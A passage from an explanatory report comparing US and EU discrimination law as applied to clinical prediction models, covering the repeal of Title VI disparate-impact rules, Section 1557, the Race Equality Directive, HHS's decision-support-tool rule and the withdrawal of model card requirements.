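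Health agencies have taken the same position. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, quotes a federal rule on kidney transplant payments, in force since July 2026, which states that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule followed comments from America First Legal, a conservative legal group, which argued that the previous version of the payment scheme violated Title VI and Section 1557. Its objection did not concern the waiting-time credit. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had broken both laws in its admissions.

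None of these documents forbids a hospital to replace cost with illness as a model's label, but under the Bondi guidance the reason for the change matters a great deal. If a hospital retrains its model because cost is a poor measure of medical need, that reason would hold even if all its patients were white. But if its records show that it tried different labels until the Black share of enrolment reached a target, a future plaintiff would already have most of the evidence needed for a discrimination case.

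## Neutral models with unequal effects: disparate impact and indirect discrimination

The care-management score trained on cost used the same formula for every patient and no information about race, so a claim of disparate treatment against it would be weak. The case better fits disparate impact, the US term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The EU counterpart is indirect discrimination. The two tests look similar as written, but since 2025 the US government has removed most of its own version for race, while the EU version remains in force.

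### The five steps of the US test

Courts built the test under Title VI largely by borrowing from employment law, where the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). A federal appeals court gave a standard version in Elston v. Talladega County Board of Education, a 1993 case about schools in Alabama. A claim goes through five steps:

1. The claimant identifies a specific neutral practice, such as a rule, an exam or a threshold. A general complaint that a hospital's care is unequal is too vague.
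2. She shows that the practice has a disproportionate adverse effect, meaning that it harms her group more than others. This usually takes statistics.
3. She shows that the practice caused the difference.
4. The defendant must then show a substantial legitimate justification, which has to be a real and important need of the programme.
5. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need about as well.

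Linton v. Carney, a 1990 case, applied the effects rule to health care. Tennessee let nursing homes limit the number of beds they set aside for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Black people made up 39.4% of the state's Medicaid population but only 15.4% of Medicaid patients in nursing homes. Without requiring proof that Tennessee intended this result, the judge found that the policy had an unlawful disparate impact and ordered the state to produce a plan to correct it.

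### Agency rules and Alexander v. Sandoval

Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" but does not mention effects. The ban on discriminatory effects came from federal agencies, which Title VI authorises to issue rules that "effectuate" the statute. The health department of the time issued the first such rules on 4 December 1964, five months after the Civil Rights Act became law (Department of Justice, 2025). The Justice Department adopted similar rules in 1966 and extended them in 1973.

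eCFR's *Nondiscrimination Under Programs Receiving Federal Assistance* preserves the HHS version as it stood in June 2026, shortly before its repeal. A hospital or other recipient, when deciding what services to provide and to whom, could not "utilize criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of" discriminating by race, colour or national origin. The ban also applied to anything the recipient did through a contract. It therefore suited purchased prediction models well, since a threshold on a risk score is a criterion for deciding who gets a service and a software licence is a contract.

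The Supreme Court limited who can enforce these rules in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001). Alabama gave its driving-licence test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it, arguing that the policy had a discriminatory effect based on national origin. She won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four without deciding whether the policy was discriminatory. It reasoned that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, so private individuals cannot sue under the statute to enforce agency rules that also forbid discriminatory effects.

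The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the effects rules were valid, although it saw "considerable tension" between them and its earlier decisions. After that, only federal agencies could enforce the rules, chiefly by investigating complaints and threatening to withdraw funding. They seldom did, and the Department of Justice calls its own enforcement since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". The department made about 5,900 funding awards in the 2023 financial year, but counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews for the five years from 2020 to 2024. It does not track how many of those concerned effects only.

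### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Rules under Title VI need presidential approval, and the order revoked the approvals that earlier presidents had given to the Justice Department's disparate-impact rules. It also directed the Attorney General to start repealing such rules at every agency, and agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law against disparate impact, whatever the protected characteristic. *Administration Takes New Approach to Non-Discrimination Laws That Could Weaken Protections* (2025), a bulletin from CHLPI, Harvard Law School's health law centre, pointed out that an executive order cannot change a statute or overrule a court. But the Title VI ban on disparate impact existed only in regulations,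 which agencies can change.

The Justice Department repealed its effects rules on 10 December 2025. The Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April, the Department of Transportation (2026) in June, and the Department of Education (2026) on 24 July. The HHS rule, which matters most for hospitals, took effect on that same July day. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, the provisions that HHS removed include:

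- the ban on criteria or methods of administration with a discriminatory effect;
- the duty of a recipient that has discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the consequences;
- the permission to give special consideration to race, colour or national origin so that a programme reaches groups it does not adequately serve.

These descriptions match sections 80.3(b)(2), 80.3(b)(6)(i) and 80.5(j) of the old regulation. Because the duty to overcome past discrimination is gone, a kidney transplant hospital that restored waiting time to Black patients can no longer argue that, if its use of the race term was discrimination, federal rules required it to repair the damage.

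HHS issued the rule without asking for public comments. Federal law does not require agencies to ask for comments on rules about grants and benefits. HHS had a policy from 1971 of asking for them anyway, but dropped it in March 2025. No court challenge to the rule appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Unequal results still count as evidence. HHS announced that its civil rights office "will also consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence" when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. The Justice Department also kept its requirement that recipients have data available on the race and ethnicity of the people who benefit from their programmes.

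The framework for using this evidence comes from Village of Arlington Heights (1977), a Supreme Court case about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for low-income housing. Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) note in a law firm's client alert, *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, that unequal impact is one factor in proving intent under that decision. Other factors include the history behind a policy, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said. Impact alone is enough only when the pattern is so stark that nothing except race could explain it, and a gap in enrolment would rarely meet that standard. But if a hospital's own analysts had reported the gap and managers had shelved the report, an investigator would have further evidence bearing on intent.

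Hontos and colleagues expect the immediate effect of the Justice Department's repeal to be more academic than practical. That is a fair forecast of lawsuits, since private claims ended in 2001 and the agencies brought few, but it understates the change for hospital compliance staff. Title VI no longer gives them a legal reason to look for unequal racial effects when nobody suspects a bad motive. Federal bans on disparate impact survive in employment law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* explains, and in housing law, but neither covers the treatment of patients.

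### The argument for repeal and the replies to it

The Justice Department set out its reasoning at length, and HHS relied on much the same points. The argument runs as follows:

1. Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination.
2. An agency may issue rules to carry out a statute but not to extend it.
3. The effects rules forbade conduct that Title VI permits, so they extended it.
4. They also pushed recipients to adjust their results by race, which the Constitution generally forbids.
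5. Even if the rules were lawful, their costs and the confusion they caused outweighed their benefits.

The claim that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination has the strongest legal support. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. It tied Title VI to that guarantee in Bakke (1978), and in Sandoval it described this reading of Title VI as "beyond dispute". Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law at George Washington University, nevertheless accuses the government of misrepresenting the statute. She points out that Title VI says "discrimination", not "intentional discrimination", and that the officials who wrote the first rules within months of its passage took the word to include effects. She is right about the wording and the history, but neither would allow a claimant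 to overcome Sandoval in court.

It is less clear whether the agencies exceeded their powers. A regulation can sometimes forbid more than the statute does if this helps prevent violations. Institutions seldom write down a racial motive, so a ban on unjustified effects can catch intentional discrimination that nobody could prove. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* makes a related point about barriers that "may appear neutral on paper". The Department of Justice considered the argument about prevention but said the rules covered far too much lawful conduct to count as a precaution. It also cited Loper Bright (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The government may well be right, but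 the Supreme Court has never struck down the effects rules, and Rosenbaum stresses that Sandoval left them standing.

The claim about racial adjustment is weaker, at least in medicine. HHS states in its rule, in a passage quoted by Brossi and Crossan (2026) in *Holland & Knight Health Dose*, that disparate-impact liability leads recipients into "the intentional use of race and racial balancing". Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS civil rights office, said the department would not press hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". But Rosenbaum credits the effects rules with interpreters, clinics in underserved districts and outreach workers, none of which requires a hospital to treat individual patients differently by race. Neither does retraining a model on illness instead of cost. A hospital must compare results by race to discover the problem, but the Justice Department still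 expects recipients to hold the data for such comparisons. The objection has little force against a hospital that replaces a bad measure of need, though it has real force against one that keeps changing its model until the racial shares are equal.

The Justice Department says its policy reasons would justify repeal even if the old rules were lawful, so a challenger would have to defeat those reasons as well. The department treats the rules as a heavy burden on recipients, but it also says that few can have relied on them because enforcement was so rare, and it could not quantify the savings from repeal. Both claims could be true if recipients spent money on compliance out of caution, but the department does not measure that spending.

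### What remains of Section 1557, ground by ground

HHS repealed only its Title VI effects rules. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is a separate statute, but it forbids discrimination "on the ground prohibited under" four older laws and uses their enforcement procedures. Whether it covers unintended effects therefore depends heavily on the ground of discrimination.

| Ground | Main rule on unintended effects | Position in December 2026 |
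|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, national origin | HHS Title VI regulation | Repealed; Section 1557 probably no longer reaches them |
| Sex | A few clauses in the HHS Title IX regulation, on matters such as admissions tests and jobs | Weak for patient care |
| Age | HHS regulation under the Age Discrimination Act | In force, with a broad exception |
| Disability | HHS regulation under section 504 | In force; appeals courts disagree about private suits |

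**Race, colour and national origin.** Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. Congress passed the law in 2010, when the Title VI rules on discriminatory effects had been in force for more than 45 years, to open health care to people whom insurers and hospitals had excluded. Congress could also have meant the word "ground" in Section 1557 to refer only to race itself, leaving courts free to apply a broader standard than Title VI's.

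The case against the claimant's reading is stronger. If Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, a court can easily conclude that Section 1557 prohibits only that on the same ground. The 2024 regulation under Section 1557 doesn't help her, because it relies on the Title VI regulation for specific prohibitions on racial discrimination, and HHS has now deleted the effects clause from that regulation. She would have to strain to argue that a cross-reference within one agency's own rules preserves the text as it stood in 2024. She also couldn't count on a future administration's interpretation. The O'Neill Institute's *Legal Challenges Against ACA's Section 1557 Anti-Discrimination Protections* explains that since Loper Bright, courts have read Section 1557 without deferring to HHS.

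HHS has not repealed the separate duty in the 2024 regulation to look for the risk of discrimination in decision support tools. A hospital can violate that duty even if no one proves that its model had an unlawful effect.

**Sex.** Congress modelled Title IX on Title VI, so courts tend to apply Sandoval to it too. The HHS regulation under Title IX has no general ban on unintended effects like the one HHS removed for race. A model that missed heart disease in women because its training data came mostly from men would therefore be hard to challenge under Section 1557 on the basis of disparate impact alone. If the hospital knew about the failure and did nothing, a claimant could try to prove intentional discrimination.

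**Age.** The HHS age regulation forbids actions that have the effect of excluding people because of their age. However, it permits a recipient to use a factor other than age, even one that affects age groups differently, if that factor has a direct and substantial relationship to the programme's normal operation. Most clinical inputs, such as recent hospital stays or kidney function, would usually qualify, but an input with no plausible connection to the programme's purpose would not.

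**Disability.** The leading case is Alexander v. Choate (1985). Tennessee planned to cut the hospital days Medicaid covered from 20 a year to 14. Among patients who had used hospital care in one recent year, 27.4% of disabled patients had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of others. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that section 504 covers some unintended effects, but it refused to treat every unequal effect as a violation, because almost any limit on care affects disabled people more. It asked whether disabled people still had meaningful access to the benefit the state offered, and held that 14 days on the same terms as everyone else met that standard.

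Appeals courts have since drawn opposite conclusions from Choate. In CVS Pharmacy v. Doe, people with HIV objected to an insurance plan that required them to get their drugs by mail, because they could no longer talk to a pharmacist and feared for their privacy. The appeals court for the western states allowed the claim to proceed. In a similar case from Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that section 504 does not cover disparate impact at all. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the CVS case but dismissed it in 2021 before ruling, so the question is still open, as CHLPI notes.

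The HHS disability regulation still forbids methods of administration with a discriminatory effect, and HHS can in principle enforce it, but the executive order directs the department not to make that a priority. HHS has also begun to retreat from other parts of the regulation. At the end of August 2026 it joined a group of states suing it, and asked the court to strike language favouring care in the community over care in institutions, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026).

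### Indirect discrimination under the Race Equality Directive

In the EU, the legislation itself bans unintended racial effects. Article 2 of Directive 2000/43 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". Whatever the motive, the practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

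Article 3 lists health care as part of social protection and also covers services available to the public, so the directive applies to state hospitals, private clinics and health insurers. It does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and country of birth is not the same as ethnic origin. In Jyske Finans (2017), the EU Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender asked a customer for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, outside the EU. A claimant who finds that a model works badly for "migrants" as a whole may therefore have to show which ethnic group it disadvantages.

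To pass the justification test, usually called proportionality, the hospital must name a legitimate aim, such as reducing avoidable admissions, and its practice must help achieve that aim. There must be no less harmful practice available that would achieve the aim equally well. The harm to the group must also not be out of proportion to the benefit.

Article 8 makes it easier for a claimant to win on these points. She must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The hospital must then prove that there was none, and it must also prove any justification it offers. National law may allow her to use statistics, but the directive does not require them. Because the directive uses the words "would put", a court can consider a practice's likely effects as well as those it has already had.

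A patient rarely has access to a model's scores, and EU law only partly solves that problem. In Meister (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The Court of Justice held that the equality directives gave her no right to the information, but that a national court could take the employer's refusal into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The Court went further in Danfoss (1989), a case on equal pay for women, where it held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory. Lawyers could make the same argument about an unexplained risk score, although the Court has not yet applied it to one.

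### CHEZ and the electricity meters

The Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the Race Equality Directive in July 2015, in CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (C-83/14). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in a district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa where most of the residents were Roma. The electricity company CHEZ had fixed every meter in that district to pylons six or seven metres above the ground, while elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova could not read her meter and suspected she was paying too much.

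She was not Roma, but the Court let her rely on the directive because a measure aimed at the district put her at the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. This matters for medical models that use postcode as an input. A white patient whose score falls because she lives in a mainly minority neighbourhood could also have a claim.

The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judge but gave detailed instructions. If the company had adopted or kept the practice for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, that was direct discrimination, for which the directive has no general defence. Evidence could include the company's statements that Roma people did most of the tampering, its failure to produce proof of the damage it alleged, and the fact that the practice covered the whole district regardless of how individual customers behaved.

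If the practice was neutral, the judge had to consider indirect discrimination. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be serious or obvious. Preventing fraud and protecting the electricity supply were legitimate aims, but the company had to prove that the problem existed in that district and that less harmful means could not solve it. Even if no less harmful means existed, the judge had to weigh the company's interest against the stigma for the residents and their inability to check their own consumption. The Court indicated that the practice appeared to fail this last test.

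A hospital that defends a model on general grounds of efficiency would have a weak defence under this approach. It would need evidence that the model serves the stated aim among its own patients, and an account of the alternatives it considered.

### The gaps in EU protection

Protection is much more limited on other grounds. Directive 2004/113 forbids indirect sex discrimination in access to services, which include health care according to its preamble. The directive covers services normally provided for payment, so there is some doubt about whether it covers care that the state provides for free.

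Directive 2000/78, the employment directive, uses the same definition of indirect discrimination for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A nurse could use it against a hospital that screens its staff with a biased model, but a patient could not use it against a biased triage score. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on all these grounds, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so it gives patients no general right against discrimination.

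The European Commission tried to close the gap in July 2008 with a proposal known as the horizontal directive. It would extend protection on the four grounds to social protection, health care, education and services. Adoption requires all member states to agree, and they never have. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw little prospect of progress. Equality organisations and members of the European Parliament objected.

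National law fills the gap unevenly, so two patients with the same complaint about the same software can have different rights depending on whether they live in France or Germany. The French statute of 27 May 2008 forbids direct and indirect discrimination in health care on more than twenty grounds, including age, disability, place of residence and economic vulnerability. Outside employment, Germany's General Equal Treatment Act bans age and disability discrimination mainly in mass-market contracts and private insurance.

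### The cost-based score under both tests

Obermeyer and colleagues measured almost everything a claimant would need for a disparate-impact case against the care-management score. The claimant could easily specify the practice as selecting patients for extra help by predicted cost, with a cut-off at the 97th percentile.

The main dispute would be whether the score has an adverse effect. The study's figures imply that about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients scored above the cut-off, so the hospital could argue that the score favours Black patients. The claimant would reply that the programme is for very ill people, so the proper comparison is between equally ill patients, among whom the score puts Black patients at a disadvantage. Her comparison is better because it matches the programme's purpose, but she would have to persuade a court of that before her statistics could establish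 an adverse effect.

To contest causation, the hospital could blame unequal access to care, which arose outside the model and had kept Black patients' costs down. But the choice of label was also a cause, since changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group.

The strength of the justification depends on the programme's purpose. Predicted cost is a poor guide if the hospital wants to help the sickest patients. It is more defensible if the hospital wants to save money, since the top group chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model's top group. A claimant could then propose the model trained on avoidable costs, such as emergency visits. Its top group accounted for somewhat less of total spending but included more Black patients, and the model focused on spending that a nurse might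 prevent. She could also point to the combined index of health and cost that the manufacturer tested, which removed most of the racial gap in illness.

On this evidence, a claimant in Ohio would have had a good case under the old US test, but she now has almost no way to bring it under federal law. Sandoval prevents her from suing over racial effects under Title VI, and since July 2026 HHS cannot act for her under its Title VI rules unless it finds intent to discriminate. Nothing in the study suggests such intent. A hospital that kept the cost label after learning of the problem would look worse, but its knowledge alone would not prove that it wanted to disadvantage Black patients.

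In Lyon, a patient who could show the same disadvantage for an ethnic group would probably win. The hospital would have to prove that predicting cost was necessary, which would be very difficult because workable alternatives exist. A defence based only on saving money would probably fail too, since the Court of Justice has repeatedly held in sex discrimination cases that budgetary reasons alone cannot justify indirect discrimination. The patient's difficulty would be establishing a presumption of discrimination at the start of the case. French hospitals do not routinely record ethnic origin, so nobody may have the figures that Obermeyer and colleagues had. She would have to rely on other facts, such as the results for particular districts or the hospital's refusal to explain the score.

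The legal positions change if the score leaves out disabled patients whose past costs are low because they could not get to a clinic. In Lyon, the Race Equality Directive would not help them, but the French statute would. In Ohio, the Sixth Circuit's 2019 decision would block a private suit over unintended effects. HHS could still investigate under its disability regulation, and it would have to decide whether a programme that selects patients by past spending gives disabled people meaningful access to the nurses.

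## The US duty to find and reduce discrimination risk in clinical tools

HHS kept one rule about clinical tools, section 92.210 of the Section 1557 regulation, when it repealed its Title VI ban on unintended racial effects.

### The three paragraphs of section 92.210

AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the rule, which has three short paragraphs:

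- Paragraph (a), the general prohibition, forbids a covered entity to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- Paragraph (b), the duty to identify, requires "reasonable efforts" to find the tools in use that have "input variables or factors that measure" any of those characteristics.
- Paragraph (c), the duty to mitigate, requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under paragraph (b).

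The duty to identify is "ongoing", so a hospital has to check again when it buys a tool or a vendor changes one. The duty to mitigate, in paragraph (c), depends on this identification, so it does not apply to a tool with no input that measures a protected characteristic.

HHS first proposed only the general prohibition. Many commenters said they could not tell what compliance involved, and some said no hospital could audit every algorithm it used. In response, HHS added the duties to identify and mitigate discrimination risk. The rule took effect in July 2024, but these two duties did not apply until 1 May 2025, to give covered entities time to prepare.

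### Which tools count

HHS's examples of patient care decision support tools in the rule's preamble include flowcharts, equations, calculators, treatment guidance, software inside medical devices, and AI that works without a clinician. The term therefore covers printed triage charts as well as neural networks.

The duty also covers prior-authorisation software, which insurers use to decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. A refusal therefore affects the care a doctor can give. HHS mentions a review tool that denied rehabilitation to members of private Medicare plans without accounting for their individual circumstances.

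Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, describes records from a Medicare pilot of such software in six states. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Those figures cover errors in general, so Medicare would have to compare the errors across groups of patients to find out whether the software discriminated.

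The rule does not cover tools for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, appointment scheduling, stock control or staffing if they are unrelated to clinical decisions that affect patient care. This exclusion is hard to defend for scheduling, because a hospital might double-book patients who a model predicts will miss their appointments, which would give those patients less time with the doctor. HHS knew of research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and it invited comments on whether to extend the rule. For now, only Section 1557's general ban on discrimination applies to such tools.

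Some commenters wanted HHS to exempt tools designed to reduce health disparities, but HHS did not. A hospital may use such tools only if they do not themselves discriminate.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule case by case. When it judges whether a covered entity has made reasonable efforts to identify its tools, it may consider these factors, among others:

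- the entity's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it;
- whether the developer supplied information about possible discrimination, or the entity itself found a protected characteristic among the inputs;
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers, reading medical journals or analysing complaints.

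OCR expects more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice, but the rule exempts nobody because of size. A hospital can rely less on the developer's assurances if it changes the threshold on a purchased risk score or uses the score on patients it was not designed for. It also cannot rely entirely on approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, because, as HHS points out, bias can appear once an approved device is in everyday use.

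A hospital does not have to obtain a tool's training data or technical details before buying it. But HHS expects the hospital to consult public sources or question the developer if it has reason to believe the tool uses a protected characteristic, or knows or should know that the tool could discriminate.

"Should know" is a broad standard because HHS itself has published many warnings. Besides kidney function tools, it has named tools that estimate the likelihood of heart failure, complications of heart surgery, vaginal birth after a caesarean, kidney stones, urinary infections, breast cancer and bone fractures. It also expects covered entities to learn from medical journals, professional associations and even news reports of reliable studies. A hospital that used one of the named tools would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the risk of discrimination.

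HHS is less specific about mitigation. Commenters suggested compulsory staff training, notices to patients and annual reports to OCR. HHS agreed that many of these ideas were good practice but required none of them, and it accepted that a hospital cannot always remove every risk of bias. It suggested replacing the race-adjusted kidney equation with the race-neutral version. A hospital that uses a tool with age as an input may only need to show that age is clinically relevant. OCR will consider whether a hospital pressures its staff to follow a tool against their own judgement.

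This flexibility helps small clinics, but it leaves a careful hospital without a clear target. The rule does not limit how much error rates can differ between groups or prescribe a method for measuring the difference.

### The gap for proxies

Cost and postcode can both act as proxies for race, as the care-management score showed for cost. Because there are so many possible proxies, HHS decided not to require covered entities to identify every tool that uses one. It advised them to "exercise caution" with tools known to use proxies, and it stressed that Section 1557 still forbids proxy discrimination.

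A hospital therefore has to examine a model that uses race as an input, even if race makes its predictions more accurate for Black patients, as in the colorectal cancer study. It may have no duty to examine a model that does not use race but underestimates how ill Black patients are. HHS had a practical reason for this limit, since almost any fact about a patient correlates with some protected characteristic. But developers had already begun to remove race from their models by 2024, and the rule is weakest for these models, in which bias is hardest to detect.

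The general prohibition covers less of the gap than it did in 2024. For race, it has probably covered only intentional discrimination since July 2026. A hospital that chose postcode as an input to exclude Black patients would be discriminating intentionally, but a claimant would find it much harder to show intent if the hospital had bought a model that happened to include postcode.

### A cost model, a triage chart and a language model

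Suppose a hospital selects patients for extra nursing with a model whose only inputs are last year's medical bills and postcode. Neither input directly measures a protected characteristic, so the duties to identify and mitigate do not apply. However, the preamble mentions algorithms that under-represent Black patients because they use past spending to predict need. The hospital should therefore know of the risk, and HHS would expect it to make inquiries.

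The real care-management score did include age and sex as inputs, so the duty to identify covers it even though the developer left race out. It is less clear whether the hospital must then reduce the racial risk as well as any risk connected with age and sex. Paragraph (c) refers to "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", without limiting this to the characteristic that the tool measures. A hospital could reply that HHS, in its preamble, expected mitigation to vary with the input, and that HHS no longer treats an unintended racial effect as discrimination under Title VI.

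On the wording alone, the broader reading is better, and it would matter a great deal because many clinical models use age or sex. The current HHS leadership is unlikely to adopt that reading for race. The reading has a firmer basis for age and disability, since HHS regulations still forbid some unintended discriminatory effects on those grounds.

Suppose a hospital uses a chart to ration ventilators in an emergency. The chart gives each patient one to four points for organ failure, adds two points for anyone over 60, and gives priority to patients with the fewest points. A 62-year-old with mild organ failure scores 1 + 2 = 3. A 40-year-old with more serious organ failure scores 2 and gets the ventilator. Because age is an input, the hospital must identify the chart and try to reduce the risk of discrimination.

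The hospital could defend the two points with evidence that patients over 60 are less likely to survive than younger patients with the same degree of organ failure. Its defence would be weaker if the points were based on older people having fewer years left to live. The chart also raises a problem of disability discrimination, even though it does not mention disability. HHS criticises triage charts that screen out disabled patients without assessing them individually or allowing for the extra time some of them need to respond to treatment. HHS has had its greatest practical effect on charts of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, OCR's investigations led six states to revise their guidelines for rationing care.

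The third tool is a language model that reads doctors' notes and recommends which patients a specialist should see first. The duty to identify probably applies to this tool, because the rule covers "factors" as well as "input variables", and a typical note opens with the patient's age and sex. Some notes also give race. The hospital might argue that the model takes only text and so has no input variables for race or sex. HHS has not settled the point.

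Reducing the risk of discrimination is harder here than for the chart, because nobody can look up how many points the model gives for age. The hospital could change only the words for race, sex or age in a set of notes and see whether the recommendations change. It could also delete those words before giving the notes to the model, but other details, such as a pregnancy or a need for an interpreter, would still reveal much about the patient, and the model might need the patient's age to make sound recommendations. If the hospital used the same model only to assign billing codes, section 92.210 would not apply.

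### The rule's status in December 2026

Section 92.210 has survived a change of administration and a lawsuit against other parts of the 2024 regulation. In Tennessee v. Kennedy, a federal court in Mississippi ruled in October 2025 that HHS had exceeded its powers by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The court vacated the relevant provisions, so they no longer have legal force. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists them. Section 92.210 is not on the list, and all the other provisions "remain in force", according to the notice.

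The fullest official advice on the rule is a letter on AI that OCR sent to covered entities on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump took office. In it, OCR reminded them of the May deadline and suggested ways to meet it. They could keep a register of their AI tools, ask vendors about inputs, let staff override recommendations and report suspect ones, and check how tools performed on real patients. The letter created no new duties.

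As of early December 2026, HHS does not appear to have issued further guidance on section 92.210 or proposed to amend it, and no penalty for violating it appears to have been reported. The lack of cases is unsurprising, because patients rarely know that a tool has influenced their care and HHS decided not to make hospitals tell them. The executive order of April 2025 also directs agencies to give low priority to unintended effects, the kind of harm that a search for biased tools would mostly find.

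### The disclosure rule for software developers

Section 92.210 applies to the hospitals and insurers that use a tool, but a hospital usually has to ask the vendor what is in a model it bought. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule, HTI-1, has required some vendors to provide this information. HHS is about to withdraw that requirement.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that HTI-1 applies to predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified product. It does not cover models that a hospital builds itself or buys separately from another company.

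Developers must give users 31 facts about each tool, together often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. Several bear directly on discrimination: whether race, ethnicity, sex or age is an input, how well the training data represent different groups, what the developer did to make the results fair, and how fair they were when tested. Developers must also manage the risks of their tools and publish a summary of how they do so.

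In December 2025 ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" the model card requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC adopted this change in its final HTI-5 rule in October 2026 but scaled back other parts of the proposal. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 proposed, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The requirements for model cards and risk management remain in force until 28 December 2026.

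ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

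On preventing discrimination, the opponents have the better argument. A hospital needs to know a model's inputs when it decides whether to buy it, even if doctors do not read the card at the bedside. ONC's reliance on the nondiscrimination rule is also circular. In 2024 HHS expected the model cards to "work in tandem" with section 92.210 by letting hospitals find out whether a tool measured race, sex or age. Two years later ONC cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason to abolish the cards. But that rule applies to a developer only if the developer is itself a covered entity, and even then it covers the developer's own use of the tool, not its answers to a hospital's questions.

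Much of the decision support in health records falls outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so that review will not replace the cards for many tools. Nonalgorithmic therefore advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital probably does not.

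The repeal may also lower the standard in section 92.210. OCR considers what information the developer gave the hospital, so a hospital that received none can more easily claim that it made reasonable efforts. But OCR also considers whether the hospital had a process for requesting information, and written questions that a vendor refused to answer would be useful evidence of that process.

### How many hospitals test for bias

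Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) used the 2024 survey. The percentages in the last two rows of the table are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models.

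| | Nong and colleagues, 2023 data | ONC, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 65% | 71% |
| Tested them for accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Tested them for bias | 44% | 74% |

In 2023, out of every 100 hospitals, 65 used predictive models, about 40 had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and only about 29 had tested them for bias. Some of the large increase in 2024 may come from how the two studies counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models. Both studies rely on hospitals' own reports, so a hospital that compared error rates across five ethnic groups could give the same answer as one that looked briefly at results for men and women. Both surveys also took place before May 2025, when the duties to identify and mitigate discrimination risk began to apply, so they can't show the effect of those duties.

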